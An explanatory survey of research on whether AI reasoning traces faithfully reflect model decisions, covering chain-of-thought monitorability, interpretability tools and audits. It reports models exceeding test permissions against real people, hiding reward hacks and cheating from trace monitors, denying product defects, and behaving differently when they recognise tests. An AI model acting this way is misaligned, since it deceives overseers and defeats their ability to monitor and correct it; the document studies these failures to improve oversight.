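An investigation of a real incident similarly compared a model's answers with its actions. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the tests. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs. In its traces, the model often wrote that the people it targeted were simulated, which would have made its actions harmless if true.

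AISI replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model again often concluded that the people were simulated, and that its justifications for this were invalid. If the model acted because of this conclusion, it should have refrained whenever it judged that real people would suffer. But it often acted even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

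The simplest explanation is that the model would have acted with or without the reason it wrote down. But a model may judge a situation differently when someone asks about it than in the middle of a task, so the belief that the people were simulated could still have influenced the decision.

Either way, anyone who predicted the model's behavior from its answers about harm would often have expected it to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the trace contains the claim that nobody real is involved.

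## When the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer

The hints in most of those experiments were easy to follow, so a model could use one without writing anything about it. On a harder task, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing intermediate steps. The text must then carry part of the computation, and a receiver can learn something about the computation by reading it. This gives the receiver a reason to trust such a trace more than one the model could have done without.

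### Why long calculations have to pass through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases the argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer computes each token through a fixed sequence of layers. A layer can use results from lower layers, including those for earlier tokens, but not from higher ones. Information gets from the top layers back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it as input.

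Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If a calculation has 150 steps and each needs the result of the one before, it takes at least three passes through the layers, so the model has to write something down at least twice before it answers. Real layers don't each do exactly one step, but they do limit how many consecutive steps the model can do between one token and the next.

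The argument needs four premises:

- The model can't do the task without writing intermediate steps.
- It did the task, and not by luck or a shortcut.
- It had nowhere else to keep its intermediate results.
- It uses words with roughly their ordinary meaning.

If all four hold, the trace contains information that the model used, in a form people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that the models of 2025 met these conditions on sufficiently hard tasks. Models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do, but nothing in their design prevents them from using words with private meanings. The premise about storage is harder to apply to agents, because an agent can also save results in a file or have a tool do the calculation. A receiver would then need the tool logs as well as the trace.

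This conclusion applies only to the steps that the model had to write out to reach the answer. A model that may need text to add a long column of figures can still prefer one total over another without writing that preference down. Even on a hard task, the trace may therefore show only harmless reasoning and omit the incriminating part, which the model computes internally.

Models also write out reasoning that they don't need. This habit makes many traces informative in practice, but a model can break a habit.

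### METR's test with harder clues

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the argument by making hints harder to use. METR gave models math questions they had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles, such as one where the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle.

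METR also asked each model to solve each clue on its own, without writing anything first. METR classed a clue as requiring a trace if the estimated probability that the model would answer correctly was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required a reasoning trace, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labeling errors. This strongly supports the argument, at least for the 2025 models tested.

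However, a trace can show a model's steps without disclosing where they came from. In METR's example, a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. The trace contains all the arithmetic but gives a false source for it. METR counted such a trace as faithful under a relaxed standard, but not under a strict one that required the model to acknowledge the clue. By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

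METR then gave another model the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well on clues the model could use without writing out its reasoning. But the runs with clues used questions the models couldn't solve alone, while the genuine solutions came from questions they could sometimes solve. The detector may therefore have caught many cases because the trace showed a failed attempt followed by a sudden correct answer. A purchasing agent swayed by a brochure would leave no such sign, because an agent that cared only about price would also choose B.

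METR, which is mainly interested in dangerous behavior, argues that planning covert sabotage is probably complex enough for a model to benefit from writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers this likely for many of the most severe risks but leaves open whether it holds in general. Some harmful actions take little reasoning, and their number will grow as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

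### How much models can do without a trace

An experimenter can test whether a model needs its trace by telling it to answer immediately and seeing which problems it still solves. Success shows that the model could do the task without the trace, but failure is weaker evidence that it needs the trace, because it might have succeeded with better instructions.

The range of tasks that require a trace is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its work, solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models reached only about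 six minutes. The necessity argument therefore strongly supports a trace for a 20-minute problem if an earlier model wrote it, but supports it much less if Astra did. The figures are estimates of difficulty and apply only to math, so they don't show how much of a purchasing decision Astra could make without writing.

OpenAI researchers connect the trend to the way developers improve models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, reason better without a trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

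Developers will find this hard to avoid, because pretraining directly optimizes for lower perplexity. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the relationship is consistent and that every leading developer should publish its own figures. A company planning a new model could then estimate how much the model could do without written reasoning.

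Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect, according to Wang and colleagues. One such change is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example ran its layers three times per token, it could do 180 steps in a row, and the 150-step calculation would no longer have to appear in the text. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI disputes that reporting, according to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this is unintentional.

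OpenAI's documentation for the model, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can use the trace. A receiver can respond by choosing a model that has to write out more of its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, and that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. The most capable agent may therefore not be the best choice for a company that needs to audit its purchases.

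### How well models control what the trace shows

A model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer may still have some choice about what it writes. If it can do the necessary calculation while leaving out what a reader is looking for, the trace will contain reasoning the model used but be a poor guide to the rest of its decision. Researchers estimate this ability by giving models instructions about their traces and counting how often they comply.

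OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results in March 2026 from CoT-Control, a test that combines more than 13,000 tasks with instructions such as writing the trace in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The 13 models tested complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They usually understood the instruction, since they often wrote that they were failing to follow it and then kept failing.

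Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on math cut one small model's score by more than 90%. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores only slightly.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the low scores. An instruction about the trace makes compliant openings more likely, but the model's usual openings remain even more likely. The low scores may therefore reflect these usual openings as much as an inability to comply, and further training could change how the model opens its trace.

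Some models already had more control than OpenAI's results suggested. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model. Nobody noticed when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. OpenAI's March result, which appears to contradict this, came from one small model trained on math. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise found that how much reinforcement learning improves monitorability depends on the training data. Reinforcement learning most likely has no single effect on control. Wang and colleagues still expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

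AISI's December tests suggest the same. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often they leave things out unprompted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* describes it as an open question whether models with more control over their traces are harder to monitor.

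Training can also change what a model mentions in its trace, even without an instruction to do so. Cheng quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes an experiment on reward hacks, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When the training process had access to the model's traces, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that access, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

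### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Developers may be able to counter some of these trends. Rewarding a model for traces that a monitor approves of is risky, because the model may learn to write acceptable traces without changing what it does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead rewards traces for carrying information about the model's own output. The method needs no monitor and no examples of good or bad behavior.

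The quantity they want to raise is the conditional mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace *zᵢ* and output *oᵢ* is

*rᵢ* = (1/|*oᵢ*|) × [log *p*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*))],

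where |*oᵢ*| is the length of the output in tokens. The first logarithm uses the output's probability after its own trace, and the second uses its average probability over all the traces for that prompt.

Suppose the purchasing agent writes two traces and its output is a single token, A or B. The probability of B is 90% after the first trace, which compares the quotes correctly, and 10% after the second, which misreads B's price. The average is 50%, so if the agent picks B after the first trace, the reward for that trace is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If both traces had been "I weighed all relevant factors" and the probability of B had been 90% after each, the average would also have been 90% and the reward would have been zero.

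Two additions make this safer. The first gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of the traces for each prompt, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. The second penalizes the model when its output after a trace differs from what the original model would have produced after the same trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "the weather is fine" whenever it was about to choose B.

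Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. One model had learned to write short traces, and a judge's average score for how complete and readable they were on difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

The other two models behaved badly and wrote traces that hid it. A coding model wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others, and a customer-support model denied product defects.

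| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: cheating that a monitor detects | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support model: defects it denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support model: denials that a monitor detects | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer traces don't explain the coding result. A version of the model trained only to write more produced traces of almost the same average length, but the monitor detected only 3.9% of its cheating. Even after the new training, the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating.

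The training changed the models' behavior as well as their traces. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", where a model behaves the same way but writes about it more openly, from "replacement", where it reasons and acts differently. Much of the coding model's improvement was replacement.

The method also improved monitoring of a model whose traces nobody had degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading the trace became 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the response would be unsafe, even though the traces were slightly shorter. The traces became better predictors of the response, but tests that cut them short found no increase in their causal influence on it. The improvement seems to have come from closer agreement between the traces and the responses, since the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't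 follow it.

Evidence of greater causal influence was also weak for another model, which judged stories about people's conduct. When the prompt contained a cue toward one answer, the share of traces with at least one consequential step rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlapped and the new traces were about twice as long. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training, deliberate evasion or an improved ability to reason without a trace.

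### An easy decision and a hard one

The argument from necessity doesn't help much with the purchasing agent's decision, because a capable model can identify B as cheaper without writing anything. An engineer could confirm this by telling the agent to name a supplier immediately. If it picked B in 98 of 100 runs both with and without a trace, it evidently didn't need the trace to choose B. The trace might still be accurate, but the manager would have to test claim 6 by changing the quotes.

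Training for informative traces would not change this. A trace can't remove more uncertainty about a choice than there was to begin with. An even choice between two suppliers has one bit of uncertainty, but if the agent picks B 99% of the time, the trace can remove only about 0.08 bits. Like causal importance, the reward doesn't depend on what led the agent to write the trace, so "B is cheaper, so choose B" could earn the full reward even if the brochure had prompted the agent to write it.

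Now suppose the company has to split the order among 40 suppliers with different volume discounts, freight charges and delivery dates. The agent finds the cheapest combination in 90 of 100 runs when it writes a trace and in none when it doesn't. The trace must then contain results that the agent used, and the manager can follow the calculation and see which costs went into it.

A brochure could still influence this decision in a single step. After reading that B is the industry leader, the agent might decide to order at least 2,000 valves from B, then write several pages of calculations to find the cheapest order that meets this requirement. It would need to write out the calculations, but it could set the requirement without recording where it came from. A careful manager might notice that every combination in the trace includes at least 2,000 valves from B, but would still have to find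 out why.

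## Comparing the account with the model's internal computation

Most of the checks so far use only the model's input and the text it produces. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also look at its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. Activations are a second source of evidence about how the model reached a decision, and they do not depend on the model's description of it.

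A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as whether a text is in French, from a model's activations. It can show that information is present in the model. A circuit is a part of the model's network that carries out a particular computation, such as adding two numbers. Researchers trace circuits to try to find out what the model does with the information.

The valve company can use these methods only if its agent runs on a downloadable model, because customers of a closed model cannot see its activations. The company does not need to have saved the activations. An engineer can feed the original files and trace back into the same model, which will compute the same activations apart from small rounding differences.

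### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's account of how it did a sum with a circuit inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method taught in schools, and each step is correct.

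The researchers found two other calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the sum as near 92 by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". The other used only the last digits. The model had in effect memorized a table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found that the model used the same parts whether they gave it the bare sum or the question from the conversation.

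Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a replacement for them made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. To label the ones involved in addition, the researchers plotted each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and dropped the minor ones. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

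An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when Claude completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

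Tests on the sum itself gave less consistent results. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the output as the most important evidence. Their intervention method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so agreement between the predicted and observed effects on those features can be trivial.

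They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but training shaped its method of adding separately, and nothing forced the two to match. The account therefore passes a check of its content but fails a check of whether it describes what produced the answer. A purchasing agent could likewise have learned to write "because of the price" from the many purchasing memos that contain such a phrase.

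The method has large gaps. The researchers report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. It also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from at each step, so an engineer could use it to trace what the agent did with information from B's brochure, but not to explain why the agent drew on the brochure.

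### Asking for a rule the model has just learned

The addition example covers one skill of one model. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes experiments on tasks designed so that the experimenters know what the model must compute. In the most useful experiment, each prompt contains two random tables, one giving a number for each of several Greek letters and the other giving a color for each number. The model sees two letters and has to name a color.

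Suppose alpha is 14, beta is 9, and the second table pairs 5 with green. The model has to subtract the smaller number from the larger, which gives 5, so the correct answer is green. The prompt never mentions subtraction, so the model must learn the rule from examples. The tables change every time, so it can't memorize the answers, and it has to answer without writing anything first. The experimenters know that the intermediate values should be 14, 9 and 5.

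They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on this task, on sorting numbers, on chess puzzles and on an invented board game. They then asked each model to justify its answer. For every task except chess, they also asked it to state the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the real rules, judged the replies. Training made the models more accurate on every task, but they generally could not explain what they had learned and made up incorrect reasons instead. On chess and the board game, their explanations did not improve as their play did.

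The models did better, though not reliably, at explaining that they sorted numbers in increasing order. But anyone would guess that rule, so a correct explanation could be a guess. In a variant of the table task where the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, the models stated the rule correctly a substantial share of the time. The experimenters later realized that the models had guessed it about as often before training, when they had no learned rule to report.

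A correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if a model that had never learned the task would be less likely to give it. The explanation "I chose B because of the price" fails this test because any model that had read the purchasing rules would give it, even one that took no part in the decision.

When allowed to write out their reasoning, both models learned to play the board game, but their reasoning was incoherent and they still could not state the rules. gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them.

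These results have several weaknesses. The experimenters inferred the intermediate steps from the design of the task and did not look for them in the activations. Both models are small, the training was narrow, and long training on chess damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. In other research, models could report how much weight they had learned to give different factors when estimating house prices. Choosing a supplier is more like that task than like a board game, so a purchasing agent might describe its decisions better than these models did.

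### VERITAS: classifying traces from activations

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for routine checks. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, an automatic method that uses activations to classify a chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful.

1. A model reads the question and the trace. VERITAS records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, divides the trace into five equal parts, and averages the activations for each layer and part.
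2. It relates the activations to words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, a matrix *J*ℓ estimates how a small change in the activation *h* would affect the last layer, at that token and later ones. If *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every word, then *W* *J*ℓ *h* shows roughly how strongly the activation disposes the model to write each word.
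3. From pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, it finds "anchor" words whose scores tell the two apart. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly present for faithful traces.
4. For a new trace, it measures how closely the activations match the anchors, in which layers and parts they match, and how the matches change along the way.
5. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of these measurements, turns them into a probability that the trace is faithful.

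Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the method's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful traces. Calling every trace unfaithful would therefore score only 50%, even though 889 of the 1,016 traces in their largest set are unfaithful.

| Type of question | Traces | Qwen3-4B as reader | Llama 3.1 8B as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a misleading hint | 1,016 | 85.2% | 88.4% |
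| Algebra | 354 | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Logic | 400 | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Common misconceptions | 389 | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Biomedical questions | 161 | 64.1% | 62.1% |

VERITAS averages about 74%, compared with 64% for a simple probe on the last token of the trace and 54% for a language model that judges only the text. The judges were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have closed part of the gap. The VERITAS figures are probably a little too high because they are for its best-scoring configuration.

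Wang and colleagues also trained the method on one of the four smaller sets and applied it unchanged to the others, where it kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy. With Qwen as the reader, average accuracy fell from about 72% to about 64%. Guessing gives 50%, so the method lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on Llama's activations and applied to Qwen's kept 81% to 89% of its accuracy, which works out to only 56% to 60%.

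A more serious problem is that, for most traces, the activations come from a model that didn't write the trace. Ten models wrote the traces with hints and four wrote the rest, but the activations always come from Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. For most traces, VERITAS therefore measures how a second model responds to the finished text, not the computation that produced it. The labels don't depend on that computation either. Experts labeled the traces in the four smaller sets, and a trace with a hint counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint.

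VERITAS is thus closer to skilled reading of traces than to inspection of the model that wrote them. If the brochure persuaded the purchasing agent but the agent's trace contained only a sound comparison of prices, a second model reading that trace would have little evidence of the brochure's influence. Applying the same method to the activations of the agent's own model would better test whether internal activity can expose such an omission.

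### Turning activations into sentences

Single words give only a rough idea of what a model is representing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to describe activations in sentences. Nobody has correct descriptions to train it on, so they use two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and has to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that make the error small. The researchers score the pair by

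1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. For three Claude models, the pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be false even when the score is high, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But many statements were false. For Claude Opus 4.6, the input text supported 64% of the verbalizer's claims about general themes and only 24% of its claims about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that reappeared at several neighboring tokens were more reliable.

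A later experiment on a small model shows that a high score does little to guarantee that a verbalizer's claims are true. A verbalizer that started its training on deliberately false descriptions scored 0.68, and one that started on honest descriptions scored 0.70. Fewer than 1% of the first verbalizer's claims were true, compared with only about 8% of the second's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and test them in other ways. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at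 a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect.

This is close to what the manager needs for claim 7, that the brochure had no influence. The model's output did not mention the influence, a decoder suggested it, and an intervention confirmed it. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

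Another case concerned an agent's report of a tool result. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph, which does not involve the verbalizer, also showed features for a number ending in 91 before the tool call. The model drew on both numbers for its answer, but more strongly on its own. A tool log would have shown the mismatch but not the reason for it.

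Some hypotheses, such as that a model suspects it is being tested, have no such record to compare with. The researchers changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower this suspicion, for example by making a test more realistic. The descriptions generally changed in the expected direction, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but if 20% of them mention this suspicion, that doesn't mean there is a 20% chance that the model suspects a test.

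In a harder trial, AI investigators had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Investigators with a verbalizer could find the cause without seeing the training data. But the output of verbalizers trained on a later layer of the same model did not mention the scoring system, so a decoder may miss an influence only because it was applied to the wrong layer.

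Other decoders, called activation oracles, answer specific questions about an activation. An engineer could ask one whether the brochure affected the choice, but the question itself may suggest a story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten points, and that the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up explanations. The verbalizer gets no question, but it is still a full language model and can infer more than the activation contains. From an activation that represents a low quote from B, it might write that the agent prefers B for its price, because a reader would expect that.

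The method also requires a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. For a long agent run, someone has to choose which tokens to examine.

### Information that the model has but does not use

An accurate reading of an activation may still pick out information that had no effect on the agent's decision. An agent that has read the brochure probably represents B's claim to be the industry leader somewhere in its activations, whether or not the claim influenced the order. Finding the claim with a probe shows only that the information was available to the agent.

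To find out whether a model used a particular internal feature, an engineer has to change the feature and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way. They also found such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route through Texas.

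In the valve case, the engineer could suppress the features for "industry leader" and see whether the agent still picks B. Unlike removing the brochure, this leaves the files unchanged, so the agent cannot react to a missing document. The test can still miss the brochure's influence if the brochure worked through features the engineer did not find, such as those for a general impression of reliability. Like a rerun without the brochure, it will also miss that influence if the low price was enough by itself.

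An intervention can also push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to make Opus 4.6 rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", they succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. If an engineer suppressed a group of features and the agent then chose erratically, this would not show that those features had caused its original choice.

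### When several circuits fit the same behavior

Suppose the intervention works cleanly. The engineer may still have found only one of several explanations that would pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this with networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, for example:

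- (*x* or *y*) and not (*x* and *y*)
- (*x* and not *y*) or (*y* and not *x*)

These have different intermediate results, so one might expect a causal test to show which of them a network uses.

The researchers first took candidate algorithms and looked for units that could hold their intermediate results. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, copied the values of those units into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. Two algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several sets of units. The researchers then started instead with parts of the network that could compute the function on their own. They found many such circuits, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

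Interventions can therefore distinguish information a network uses from information it ignores without showing which algorithm it follows. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Two true-or-false inputs give only four cases to test, and a richer task offers more chances to rule out a wrong explanation, but a larger network also contains many more candidate circuits.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add them with a "Clock" algorithm that works with angles, like the hand of a clock. Interventions also supported this account. It may be partly compatible with the estimate and lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the two sound quite different, since a point on a spiral can represent both a number's size and, through its angle, its last digit. The studies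 examined different models, so neither directly confirms the other. Both give reason not to assume that a model used the school method when it says it carried the 1.

One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the model's behavior or allow people to control it. This would often be enough for the manager, who wants to know whether the brochure affected the order and doesn't need the exact algorithm. If every circuit that passes the tests includes a path from the brochure to the choice of B, it doesn't matter which circuit is the right one. If only some do, the tests have not settled claim 7.

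Researchers who want a unique explanation can use a stricter criterion or require an explanation to meet several. For the brochure, an engineer could look for a path in an attribution graph, suppress the features along it, and separately rerun the agent without the brochure. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to fail in the same way. In the rigged-tool case, the attribution graph was useful because it generates no text and so could not have made up the verbalizer's story about 491. A second verbalizer trained on the same data might well have repeated the story.

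## Why passed checks do not certify the decision process

Suppose the purchasing agent's note passes every check the manager can arrange. The figures match the suppliers' quotes, the log shows the certificate lookup, a proof ties the text to the right model, and the agent picked A in a rerun where B was more expensive. These results don't establish that the agent decided in the way it wrote, because an agent that decided differently could have passed the same checks.

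### Two agents with the same results

Two hypothetical agents choose between suppliers, and both always write that they chose on price. The price agent picks the cheaper supplier. The brochure agent picks the supplier whose brochure is in the files, and compares prices only if there is no brochure.

| Files | Price agent | Brochure agent |
|---|---|---|
| B is cheaper, B's brochure included | Picks B | Picks B |
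| B is cheaper, no brochure | Picks B | Picks B |
| B is more expensive, no brochure | Picks A | Picks A |
| B is more expensive, B's brochure included | Picks A | Picks B |

The top row is the real order. Suppose an engineer removes the brochure and sees no change, then raises B's price in the same files and sees the agent switch to A. These results seem to support claims 6 and 7, that price was the reason and that the brochure had no influence, but the brochure agent produces the same results even though both claims are false of it.

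For each tested input *x*₁ to *xₙ*, an agent returns an account and a decision. A check that uses only this information is a rule *V* that turns the list of inputs, accounts and decisions into a verdict. If two agents return the same account and decision for every tested input, their lists are identical, so any *V*, however sophisticated, gives both the same verdict.

The checker still cannot tell the two agents apart if it chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers. Both agents face the same opening test and answer it identically, so the checker picks the same next test for both, and so on to the end. If the agents are partly random, the argument still holds as long as both give each possible answer with the same probability. A check that accepts the price agent 95% of the time will then also accept the brochure agent 95% of the time. Comparing the accounts with outside records does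 not help, because the suppliers' quotes are the same whichever agent read them.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a statistical version of the argument. Let *o* be everything an auditor can observe and *z* the hidden reason. A theory about hidden reasons assigns a probability *q*(*z* | *o*) to each reason, given the observations, so the joint probability is

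*p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*).

Adding up *p*(*o*)*q*(*z* | *o*) over all possible reasons *z* gives *p*(*o*), because the probabilities *q*(*z* | *o*) add up to 1. Every choice of *q* therefore fits the observations equally well. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 orders, and in each the cheaper supplier was also the one with a brochure. The theory that price decided all of them and the theory that brochures decided 400 of them predict the same records. An auditor may prefer the simpler theory, but the records provide no evidence for it.

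### What could tell them apart

The case in the bottom row of the table distinguishes the two agents in a single run. Thinking of that case is hard because an agent's files may contain hundreds of details that could combine in this way.

Well-chosen inputs can reveal a lot about a model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model investigated 32 medical prediction models only by querying them, then wrote a substitute for each. A typical run took 16 minutes. For every model, the substitutes' average R² on test inputs was at least 0.923, where 1 is a perfect match. A substitute that matches this well may still miss a rule that applies only to rare patients.

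Measuring something other than the decisions can also help reveal a compromised model. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a reliable model and a compromised one whose predictions had the same certified properties, including certified accuracy. A check on their explanations distinguished them, as did their accuracy in deployment.

Tests also reveal less if the agent can recognize them. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An agent with this ability could follow prices during tests but follow brochures in real use. The engineer could then try all four rows of the table without seeing a difference.

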